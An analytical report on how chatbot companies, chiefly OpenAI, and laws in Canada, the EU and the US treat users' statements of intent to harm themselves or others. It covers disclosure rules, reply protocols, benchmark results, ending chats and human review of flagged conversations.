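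Canada's Bill C-34 doesn't require companies to notify the police. DLA Piper contrasts a duty to report with the bill's transparency rules, which would only require companies to publish their policies and statistics. When it introduced the bill, the Government of Canada (2026) said chatbot services would have to be open about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations", and gave intent to harm oneself and intent to harm another person as examples. Section 58 appears to require less than this. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* describes it as covering a company's criteria for passing chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), if the company has any, so a company without criteria could presumably comply by saying it has none.

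A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would also write guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP of signs that someone will kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would thus treat intent to harm oneself and intent to harm others similarly in how the AI replies but differently in disclosure to police, which is close to OpenAI's own rule.

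The Epoch Times article objects that the RCMP might count as a "crisis intervention service", so that section 51 would expose users to police review. This seems to misread the duty. In both law firms' accounts, the company directs the user to a service, and that step does not involve sending the conversation to anyone. The article's complaint that the bill gives no framework for deciding which service suits which situation is stronger, since a suicide helpline may not know how to handle a caller who is planning to stab a colleague.

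Section 12 of the bill published by the Parliament of Canada does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Companies could still meet the duty in section 51 to interrupt users in crisis, because a chatbot has to process every message in order to answer it. The model could recognise a suicidal statement and break off without storing a flag or showing the conversation to an employee, which would intrude on privacy much less than OpenAI's system of human reviewers does.

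The bill exempts private messaging on social media, which the government says is to protect privacy, but it doesn't exempt chatbot services. If a teenager tells a friend in a private message that she wants to die, the platform has no duty under the bill, but if she tells a chatbot, it must interrupt her. This difference is defensible because a friend can respond and call for help, whereas nobody else might ever see what she wrote to a chatbot. The difference also suggests that the drafters did not consider chatbot conversations private in the way OpenAI described.

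To count as a chatbot service, a system must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed expects this definition to cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI, but finds it less clear whether it covers AI toys, which children use without a website or app. Later regulations would set the number of users above which a service must comply. The Commission could impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, a court could fine a company 20 million dollars or 5%.

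None of this is law yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the House of Commons debated the bill in October and that its heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and that the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. An opposition member cited the government's estimate that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules.

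### Europe's duty to report crimes that threaten life

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a general duty to go to the police, which American and Canadian law do not. Article 18 applies to hosting services, companies that store information at a user's request. If such a company becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a "criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety of a person" has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has.

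Suicide falls outside article 18 because the article is about reporting crime, and EU countries do not prosecute people for trying to kill themselves. A user who writes that they will do it tonight has given the company no offence to suspect, regardless of how private the conversation is or how likely the person is to die. The result would be different if someone else were urging the user on, because many EU countries punish people who encourage or assist a suicide.

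For threats to others, the duty may reach further than OpenAI's policy. OpenAI refers cases that are "imminent and credible", while article 18 requires only a suspicion that an offence is likely and doesn't specify when. A user's description of a serious plan to attack a school next spring might well meet the European test but not OpenAI's. Heise online asked which police force would receive a report under OpenAI's rule. Under article 18, the company must inform the authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't identify that state, it must inform the authorities of the country where it is established (OpenAI's European company is in Ireland), Europol, or both.

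It is unclear whether the article applies to chatbots. LexisNexis describes standalone chatbots as a "regulatory grey area" because the Digital Services Act concentrates on platforms such as social media. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that ChatGPT generates text and stores conversations only as a by-product. But users return to saved conversations, upload files and share links, and the statement of intent comes from the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025, so the company evidently accepts that the Act covers some of what it does, but this doesn't settle whether the Act covers ordinary private chats.

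Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a company to report only what it becomes aware of. Companies don't have to look for crimes, and the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. An employee who has read a threat is clearly aware of it. If only a classifier has flagged the message, the company can argue that nobody knew, much as it could under the case law on therapists.

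### When a company may disclose a conversation

Where no law requires a report, a company still needs to know whether privacy law allows one. The main American and Canadian statutes each contain an emergency exception that lets a company disclose private data when life is in danger.

| Rule | Who is bound by it | Whose danger counts | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, 18 USC 2702 | Communication and remote computing services open to the public | "Any person" | A government agency |
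| US health privacy rule (HIPAA), 45 CFR 164.512(j) | Health insurers, most health providers and their contractors | "A person or the public" | Anyone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, including its target |
| Canada's federal privacy law (PIPEDA), section 7(3)(e) | Private organisations engaged in commercial activity | "An individual" | A person who needs it because of the emergency |

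All three statutes treat danger to self and danger to others alike. Their terms "any person" and "an individual" cover a suicidal user as well as a threatened classmate. The statutes therefore neither require nor recommend OpenAI's refusal to refer suicide cases to the police, which is the company's own choice.

The Stored Communications Act is the most important of the three for a general chatbot, if it applies. It normally forbids a service to reveal the contents of users' communications. An emergency exception allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it without delay. The exception more clearly covers a user who says they will act tonight than one who describes a plan with no date. If OpenAI's reviewers were right that the shooter was not planning anything imminent in June 2025, the exception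 might not have covered a report to the police, in which case OpenAI would have needed another legal ground, such as the consent users give when they accept its terms.

The exception allows a company to give the contents of a conversation only to the government, which in practice usually means the police. When a user is suicidal, a parent or close friend is often the person best placed to help, but the company needs the user's consent to tell them. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature obtains that consent in advance. When a user threatens someone else, the same limit would stop the company from warning the potential victim directly if the warning revealed what the user had written. The company could then safely tell only the police, although a therapist in California can tell both the police and the victim.

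HIPAA is more flexible but rarely applies to conversational AI. It allows disclosure to anyone who can reasonably prevent a serious and imminent threat, and the US health department has confirmed that this includes telling a family about a patient who is a danger to themselves. But the rule covers only insurers, health providers that bill electronically, and the contractors that handle data for them. Someone who opens a ChatGPT account and writes about wanting to die is not OpenAI's patient in this sense, even if the conversation becomes medical. If a hospital gave its patients a chatbot, the company behind it could count as a contractor and would then have to follow the rule.

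PIPEDA lets a company tell whoever needs the information, which could be a mother or a threatened colleague as well as the police, but the company must inform the user in writing without delay. This notice protects a suicidal user from secret surveillance, but it could also alert someone planning an attack before police arrive. PIPEDA also has a second exception, for information about a crime that someone is about to commit. It applies only to threats against others, because suicide is not a crime in Canada.

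The companies' own terms are at least as permissive as the statutes. OpenAI's 2025 privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the safety of its users or the public. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed disclosures needed to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Neither policy ruled out a report about suicide.

Police can also start the process by asking a company for data in an emergency. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. The 28 requests were about 3.5% of the 794 government requests for user data that OpenAI reported for those six months. The figures don't show how many of the 28 concerned suicide and how many concerned violence. They also leave out cases that OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative.

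In the same six months, OpenAI made 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. US law requires online services to report such material when they know of it, which largely explains the volume. OpenAI can evidently report users in large numbers when the law requires it. But illegal images are much easier to recognise than intent, so these reports don't show that it could report threats equally well.

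### The order to release the shooter's conversations

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman did not give specific and compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access to court records. Corley called a "blanket" sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for passages about making explosives or other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked her to redact. The two sides were to propose a narrow way to file those passages under seal.

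OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley found the appeal to British Columbia's privacy law too vague. No person or public body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government wanted the logs released. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems were "a central issue" in the case.

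Her finding that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT has consequences beyond this dispute, but another company with better arguments might succeed. Whether the Act covers chatbots is a difficult question because Congress wrote it in 1986 for services that carry messages between people or store and process data for customers. ChatGPT does process data for customers, but the Act protects the contents held by such services only if the provider is not authorised to use them for other purposes, and OpenAI may use conversations to train models or enforce its rules.

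If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, neither its ban on disclosure nor its emergency exception applies. OpenAI could then disclose a user's conversations to a parent, a friend or a potential victim without violating the Act. It would also lose a possible excuse for saying nothing in June 2025. But the privacy of users' conversations would depend more on state law and on terms that the company can change.

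### How far privacy justifies the difference

Before OpenAI decides whether to call the police, software has classified the user's messages, and in some cases people have read them. That intrudes on the user's privacy whether the user has threatened to harm themselves or someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two users allege that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The allegation is unproven, but if it's true, some people who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT have lost some of their privacy to strangers who couldn't help them.

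Privacy could therefore justify treating stated intent to harm oneself differently from stated intent to harm others only in disclosure. The best argument that it does is that a statement about suicide is health information. Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law restrict what companies may do with inferences about a person's mental state. Washington also requires companies to detect suicidal users, which depends on the same inferences it restricts.

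European data protection law supports the argument more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation generally lets a company use personal data to protect someone's life, whether the user's or another person's. For health data, though, the equivalent exception applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A lucid adult who writes about suicide and wants nobody told is able to consent and has chosen not to, so a company that reported this user would need another legal ground. For a planned stabbing, the company could cite article 18 of the Digital Services Act, if that applies to chatbots.

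Still, health information and threats can overlap. The Tumbler Ridge logs contain both, since the shooter told ChatGPT about her mental health problems. OpenAI's rule would have allowed a referral if the reviewers had found an imminent threat, regardless of how much the conversation revealed about her health. Sensitivity is a good reason to disclose less, for instance only the messages about the emergency and not two years of history, but it doesn't explain why one user's sensitive conversation can go to the police and another's can't.

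EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from an American privacy group, would prevent companies from giving the police access to chats "without the proper warrant". Unless a legislature added an exception for emergencies, this stricter view of privacy would rule out referrals for both self-harm and harm to others, so it would not produce OpenAI's rule either. The Canadian Department of Justice's statement on *Bill C-34* (2026) also lists protection against unreasonable search, which people who threaten others have too, among the constitutional rights that the bill engages.

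The argument for treating intent to harm oneself differently from intent to harm others therefore rests more on the user's autonomy than on privacy, and it is weaker when the user is a child or too ill to make the decision.

Privacy is the weakest explanation for why OpenAI's rule singles out the police. The company will alert a relative whom the user has named as a Trusted Contact, and many people would feel more exposed if their mother learned that they want to die than if a police officer they will never meet again did. If OpenAI has good reason to keep the police away from suicidal users, it is more likely to be what happens when officers arrive.

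## How the assistant should reply in the conversation

The assistant has usually replied to a user's statement before a reviewer, relative or police officer hears about it. Whether the user intends to harm themselves or someone else, the assistant should refuse dangerous help, try to calm the situation and direct the user to other people. The two cases differ in how far the assistant should validate the user's feelings, what it may ask and how much information it withholds. They may soon also differ in whether the conversation continues, because OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats about violence.

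### OpenAI's rules for the two replies

ChatGPT should give a user at risk of self-harm a crisis line and encourage them to contact a mental health professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it should direct them to emergency help. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI gives much less detail on how ChatGPT should talk to someone who wants to hurt another person, and mainly covers what to withhold. ChatGPT should refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning" that could enable violence, and it should leave operational details out of its answers to neutral questions about history or prevention.

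In May 2026 OpenAI described further training that covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others together. When the conversation suggests harmful intent, ChatGPT should refuse the request, de-escalate and guide the user towards support. It should also interpret each request in light of earlier messages. Asking when an office closes is harmless on its own, but the answer could help a user plan an attack if they have spent an hour writing about hurting the people who work there.

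OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of general rules for how its models should behave. Each rule has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should put its safety boundaries ahead of the request. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on one version of the document, lists a separate rule against encouraging self-harm. Violence towards others seems to come under broader rules about imminent real-world harm, illicit behaviour and extremist agendas. This division roughly follows the law, since attacking someone is a crime and suicide generally isn't. It may also partly explain why OpenAI has written more about comforting suicidal users than about calming violent ones.

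The rules for teenagers had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret among the topics that call for extra care, but it has no separate entry for violence towards others. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new limits that partly fill the gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their question looks harmless.

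Some of the new limits apply to adults too. ChatGPT will stop reconstructing past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to spot warning signs. A historian will get the same answer as someone looking for an attack to copy, because the user's reason for asking makes no difference. OpenAI accepts that the details may be available elsewhere online, so these limits won't stop anyone determined to find them. The limits are easier to justify if the concern is that a chatbot can collect the details from many places, compare them and answer follow-up questions.

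### Two protocols side by side

OpenAI describes the replies it wants in general terms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) gives principles for responding to intent to harm oneself and intent to harm others, as part of a safety system that developers can add to an existing chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study.

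A small classifier labels each new message as safe, self-harm or harm to others, based on the message and the conversation so far. If it flags a risk, a larger model checks whether the danger is real and current. This second check rules out figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of past events that show no present danger. If the larger model confirms the risk, the system adds the protocol for that type of risk to the chatbot's instructions before the chatbot replies.

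| Part of the reply | Self-harm protocol | Harm-to-others protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or future risk, including passive thoughts of suicide, planning, questions about methods, and ambiguous statements with signs of intent | Threats, violent thoughts about identifiable people, talk of weapons together with a target, coercive control, abuse or neglect of dependants |
| Acknowledging | Empathy and validation; say openly that there is a safety concern | Calm language that focuses on safety |
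| Asking about intent | No limit on questions | Clarify whether there is a current or future risk, without probing for names, locations or timelines |
| Crisis services | A crisis line such as 988 if danger is imminent | Crisis resources once the risk is confirmed; emergency services if danger is imminent |
| Discouraging the act | Do not minimise, normalise or dismiss it | Give guidance on de-escalation |
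| Continuing the chat | Keep up a supportive dialogue and do not end the interaction | No instruction |

The self-harm protocol starts earlier than the one for violence. A passive wish to be dead is enough to trigger it, but violent thoughts count only if they concern identifiable people. If a user fantasises about shooting strangers in a shopping centre, it is unclear whether the violence protocol would start before he makes a threat. A therapist in California has to know whom to warn, but an assistant can start replying more carefully without knowing who the target is.

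The harm-to-others trigger also covers the abuse or neglect of a child or dependent adult, and some of its principles are for users who are themselves the victims. For these cases, the protocol adds safeguarding resources and an instruction not to investigate whether abuse has happened. A developer who adopts it should probably separate victims from aggressors, since a reply meant to calm an aggressor could sound like an accusation to someone who has just said that their carer hits them.

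The self-harm protocol includes validation but the harm-to-others protocol doesn't, which is reasonable because validation can easily become agreement. An assistant can tell a furious employee that being humiliated in front of colleagues hurts, but if it adds that the manager deserves what is coming, it has endorsed the grievance. The distinction between validation and agreement also matters for suicide, where the assistant can recognise someone's despair without agreeing that their family would be better off without them.

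*Asking about intent.* Under both protocols, the model should clarify an ambiguous statement before treating it as an emergency. Only the harm-to-others protocol limits the questions, presumably so that the assistant doesn't seem to interrogate the user or help them fill in a plan. The model should direct the user to emergency services when danger is imminent, but it can't ask about timing, so it has to judge this from what the user volunteers. Anyone who later reads the conversation to assess the threat will also have less information.

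Neither protocol includes a principle about refusing to give dangerous information, so refusals have to come from the chatbot's own training. If a developer added these instructions to a model that doesn't refuse reliably, the model might reply sympathetically and still give the information.

The self-harm protocol can include the 988 crisis line, while the harm-to-others protocol refers only to appropriate resources because there is no equally familiar number to give. For self-harm, a banner like Anthropic's can provide the referral instead of the model.

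*Discouraging the act.* Neither protocol has the model say "don't do it". *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-point scale for judging chatbot replies, written with psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental illness. Its criteria for violent thoughts do mention emphasising non-violence. For self-injury, a good reply suggests safer ways to cope. For suicidal thoughts, the criteria concentrate on checking for immediate danger and connecting the person with help. The scale otherwise treats the two kinds of intent mostly alike. For full marks in either case, a reply has to be compassionate, check for immediate risk, give local crisis lines, ask about a crisis plan and follow up.

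### How the paired protocols performed

Areias and colleagues tested their system on simulated conversations. They built 200 fictional patients from real accounts of mental health problems and had a language model play each one. The patients talked to two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B. When the system first confirmed a risk, the researchers continued the conversation in two versions, one with the protocol and one without. Five licensed psychologists, who did not know they were comparing two versions, rated the 662 resulting conversations. They found a risk of self-harm in 283, a risk of harm to others in 216 and no risk in the rest.

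The protocols improved the replies considerably. The estimated chance of a clear and proportionate safety response was as follows:

| Chatbot | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer weak replies, such as a general list of resources when the user needed a specific next step, or a return to ordinary conversation too soon. Such replies fell from 31.5% to 6.2% for GPT-5-chat and from 63.9% to 4.3% for Qwen. The estimate for GPT-5-chat is imprecise, partly because the psychologists often disagreed about what counted as a proportionate reply. The true gain could be from 7 to 50 percentage points.

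The share of heavy-handed replies rose slightly, from 3.9% to 5.2% for GPT-5-chat and from 6.5% to 8.1% for Qwen, though the data are also consistent with no increase. The psychologists rated replies only where they had found a real risk, so the study can't show what happens when the system triggers a protocol by mistake, for example for a novelist or someone making a dark joke.

The published results on reply quality also combine the two branches, so they don't show whether the harm-to-others protocol works as well as the self-harm one. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the researchers had to rewrite the harm-to-others stories from the viewpoint of the person intending harm, and real users planning an attack may write quite differently. Some will try to hide their intent.

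The system caught 91% of the self-harm conversations and 92% of the harm-to-others ones, but it made many more false alarms about violence. The psychologists had found a risk of self-harm in every conversation it labelled that way. Of the conversations it labelled harm to others, they had found that risk in 84% if one psychologist's concern was enough and 55% if a majority had to agree. By the stricter standard, nearly half of the users who received the reply for violent people would have received it wrongly. That error rate is tolerable if the reply is a calm question, but much less so if the system shuts the conversation down.

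The system often flagged risk later than the psychologists did. Its first flag came one turn after theirs in 14% of risky conversations and at least two turns after in another 21%. An assistant that follows the right protocol once it detects risk may already have answered a few messages as though nothing were wrong.

### How often ordinary chatbots get it wrong

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five chatbots without any added safety system. They collected 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and sent each one to every model three times, with no earlier conversation and no extra instructions. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, sorted the messages into categories and scored the replies on the five-point scale. The lowest score went to harmful replies, such as those that gave method details or treated self-injury as a reasonable way to cope. The table shows the share of replies with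 that score.

| Model | Suicidal thoughts (1,140 replies) | Self-injury without suicidal intent (417 replies) | Violent thoughts (63 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 0% |
| llama-4-scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 1.59% |
| grok-4-fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 3.17% |

All five models did worse on self-injury than on suicidal thoughts. One plausible reason is that the word "suicide" is an obvious warning sign, while someone who says that scratching their skin calms them down may seem to be describing a habit that works. A model trained to be agreeable could accept that description.

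The dataset had only 21 messages expressing violent thoughts, too few to conclude from the last column that chatbots handle these best. The figure for llama-4-scout comes from one harmful reply and the one for grok-4-fast from two. Even a model with no harmful replies could have a true rate of up to about 6%. The category also includes people frightened by unwanted urges, who are much easier to answer kindly than someone planning revenge.

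The scoring also has weaknesses. The judge's scores were within one point of the human experts' in 84% of cases, while the two experts were within one point of each other in 95%. The judge was also one of the models being tested. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer chatbots seem more reliable at the basic step of recommending outside help, judging by the September 2026 study by Nepal and colleagues.

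Single messages are a fairly easy test, though. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) examines longer conversations in which the user's distress is linked to a delusion, such as a belief that the AI is sentient or that the user has a spiritual mission. The researchers simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. The user started out calm, became increasingly distressed and expressed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm others in the last four turns. For comparison, they ran matching conversations with the same distress but no delusion.

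The delusion made some models much less likely to step in. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user to outside help during the last phase of 66% of the ordinary conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead intervened more often when the user was deluded.

When the researchers had the weaker models assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised at least 88% of the delusional turns in the last phase as moderately distressed but still failed to act on it. The researchers suspect that this problem builds as a model accepts one premise after another, and in the delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer interventions. Assessing distress did not stop the models from confirming delusions. Asking them to check for delusional beliefs and then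 work out how to respond did help, but OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, so it often had nothing to act on.

The last phase mixed self-harm with harm to others, so this study can't compare the two either. The study also left out delusions of persecution, which are probably the most relevant to violence. A man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him needs an assistant that takes his fear seriously without agreeing that he is being poisoned. If it has agreed with him for a dozen messages, it will have difficulty talking him out of confronting the neighbours.

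### Whether to end the chat

The two replies differ most in whether the conversation continues afterward. Under the self-harm protocol by Areias and colleagues, the model should keep talking. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT automatically end a chat that shows signs of someone "fixating on violence" or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI said the safeguards would begin rolling out within a few weeks of the announcement. It describes ending chats as a way to intervene earlier, and says it is working on this with experts in mental health and violence prevention.

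There is a strong argument for staying in the conversation with a suicidal user, because ending it leaves them alone with the thought and the assistant can no longer encourage them to call anyone. *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, argues that if replies contain only prohibitions and standard crisis resources, the user may learn that they can't talk about this here and may remain in danger without anyone knowing. The post is one person's opinion and offers no data, but it fits the reasons people gave in the Reddit and survey study for confiding in chatbots.

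Staying in the chat is useful only if the assistant keeps paying attention to the user's safety. Two hours of warm conversation about other things could leave a suicidal person no safer, and the weaker models in *Lost in Delusion* show how sympathy can turn into agreement.

The arguments for ending a chat about violence are weaker, though they have some force. A long conversation about hurting someone can become a rehearsal, in which the user keeps returning to the plan and the chatbot keeps responding. Each extra message gives the user another chance to get a useful detail despite the refusals, especially if the software recognises the risk late. Ending the chat also makes clear that the user has crossed a line, which another polite refusal may not do.

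But the potential victim isn't in the conversation, so ending it helps her only if further talk would have made an attack more likely. Ending it also removes any chance of the assistant persuading the user to go for a walk, call a friend or give his brother the keys to the gun cabinet. The user can also open another chatbot within a minute. If he chooses a small open model that runs on his own computer, no company will see the threat, and several such models did badly in the tests by Aquilina and colleagues.

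The rule may also catch the wrong people. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can have frightening, unwanted thoughts of hurting a child and keep returning to them, which a classifier could mistake for fixation. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note in their definition of violent thoughts that such fears may come from anxiety or OCD. Ending the chat would confirm the person's worst fear about themselves, and pausing their account would stop them from using ChatGPT to look for help. OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognise warning signs reliably, and Bot Mutiny points out that the company's announcement doesn't define them.

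None of the tests above measured what users did after the conversation, so they can't show whether dissuasion works. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't settle the question either. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly refused the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help, but neither this nor the closing of the shooter's first account prevented the attack. A single case can't show how many other people changed their minds during a chat, because attacks that users decide against go unreported.

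OpenAI could collect better evidence by comparing what users write after it ends a chat with what similar users write when the chat continues. It may not publish much of this evidence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to reporting how many chats it ends automatically.

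Until there is such evidence, the purpose of the conversation seems a better test than its subject. If the user keeps asking for help with an attack, repeated refusals achieve little, and ending the chat is reasonable. A user who is talking about the urge itself, or about the person who provoked it, should get the same patience as a suicidal user. The assistant could also direct the user to a person, as Canada's Bill C-34 would require in either kind of crisis. This would stop the user from rehearsing violence in the chat without leaving them alone, if the service they reach is prepared for people who are thinking about violence.

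### One ambiguous message in both branches

Suppose a user writes, "I can't take another day in that office. After tomorrow they'll finally understand what they did to me." The user might be about to resign, kill themselves or attack their colleagues. The classifier designed by Areias and colleagues can assign only one label, which determines the protocol the assistant uses to reply.

A reply that follows the self-harm protocol might read: "That sounds exhausting, and I'm worried about what you mean by tomorrow. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, you can call or text 988 right now. I'd like to keep talking. What happened today?"

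Under the harm-to-others protocol, the assistant might write: "You sound hurt and very angry. When you say they'll understand, do you mean you might hurt someone there? If you think you could, please stay away from the office and call 911 or someone you trust." It would not ask which colleagues the user means or when the user is due at work.

Each reply is sensible if the label is right. If the label is wrong, the user can answer truthfully and still be a danger to themselves or others. Someone who plans to shoot a manager can say no when asked about suicide, and a suicidal user can say no when asked about hurting colleagues and may also feel accused. A user who only wants to resign will find both replies strange but will probably mind the question about hurting colleagues more.

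For a message like this, the assistant should ask, "Are you thinking about hurting yourself or anyone else?" Asking about both adds only a few words, and the assistant can choose a protocol once the user has answered. If the answer is "myself", the assistant should stay in the conversation and help the user reach someone. If the answer is "them", the assistant should try to calm the user down and keep the user away from the office. Neither the protocol nor OpenAI's announcement gives a good reason to end the chat at that point.

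## How reviewers assess a flagged conversation

An employee who reviews a flagged conversation can't ask the user what "after tomorrow" means, as the assistant can, and has to judge from the text whether the user is about to resign, attempt suicide or attack someone. Clinicians who assess suicidal patients and police officers who assess threats have long experience with parts of this problem. Researchers have measured how accurate both professions' assessment tools are, and the results limit what a company can expect from human review.

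### OpenAI's review process

OpenAI described its review process on 28 April 2026. A case starts when software flags a conversation. It can also start when a user or an outsider reports a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context, in a secure system with limited access to information about the user. The reviewer decides whether the user has broken OpenAI's policies and, separately, whether the user may carry out an act of violence. For example, someone who asks for help with a threatening letter to a landlord has broken the policies but may never go near the landlord. A user who writes about a grievance for weeks may also become dangerous without ever asking for anything the policies prohibit.

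If the reviewer finds signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate the case in more depth and rate the overall risk using structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this stage for a small share of cases. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI may then refer the case to the police. The company did not say how many cases reach each stage, how often reviewers disagree or whether the experts can overrule them.

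This process applies to violence. For suicide risk, the April post mentions human reviewers only for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

### Suicide-risk assessment

A clinician who assesses a suicidal patient asks about their suicidal thoughts, any plan, access to means and past attempts. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, recommend covering four kinds of factor: the patient's history, such as earlier self-harm; things that can change, such as drinking, a failing relationship or access to means; future events, such as an anniversary or a court case; and things that protect the patient, such as a supportive family or hope. The answers help the clinician decide what to do. For example, if the patient dreads a particular date, a relative can arrange to be there.

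The assessment is also part of the care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends that the professional build a relationship with the patient and reach a shared understanding of why the patient self-harmed.

Many hospitals add a questionnaire or a score. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* reports more than 20 such tools in 32 English hospitals. The Columbia scale grades the severity of suicidal thoughts. OxSATS estimates the probability of suicide after an episode of self-harm. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* explains that OxSATS leaves out hopelessness and other psychological symptoms because its developers could not reliably get them from past records. The developers also warn hospitals not to decide on admission simply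 by whether a patient falls into a high-risk category.

### Threat assessment

The US Secret Service developed threat assessment to protect presidents, and now teaches it to police who deal with threats to schools, workplaces and public places. Its guide for state and local police, *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), divides the work into identifying people whose behaviour causes concern, assessing whether they pose a risk of violence, and managing that risk.

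In one of the guide's examples, a family calls the police about a relative who lost his job after breaking safety rules, blames his former boss for his divorce, and talks about having nothing left to lose. He has committed no crime, and the example includes no explicit threat. The police should assess him anyway, because the Secret Service cares more about whether someone poses a threat than whether they have made one. Many attackers never make an explicit threat beforehand.

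Assessors explore 20 themes. Six cover circumstances, such as recent losses, home life and criminal history. Eleven cover behaviour, including threatening messages, fixations, despair and planning. The remaining three are motive, whether the person has alarmed others, and access to weapons. The Secret Service warns assessors not to use the themes as a checklist, and says that threat assessment "is not prediction". Assessors look for whatever is driving the person towards violence and try to change it. For example, they might refer a heavy drinker who has lost his job to an employment service and an alcohol programme. Much of this resembles social work, even though assessors treat the person as a possible attacker.

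Much of the evidence behind these themes comes from studies of past attackers. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. About half of the main grievances the researchers could identify concerned how another person or an employer had treated the attacker. On average, each attacker had shown four or five worrying behaviours that other people could observe. In the 34 cases where the researchers could tell how long the planning took, 77% of the attackers had planned for at least a week. Only 10% of all 63 had researched the site, probably because most already knew it, so a reviewer who waits for questions about a building would miss most attackers like these.

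That study included only people who became shooters, so it can't show how many people with the same behaviours never become violent. Many people, for example, hold a grudge against a former employer for years without attacking anyone.

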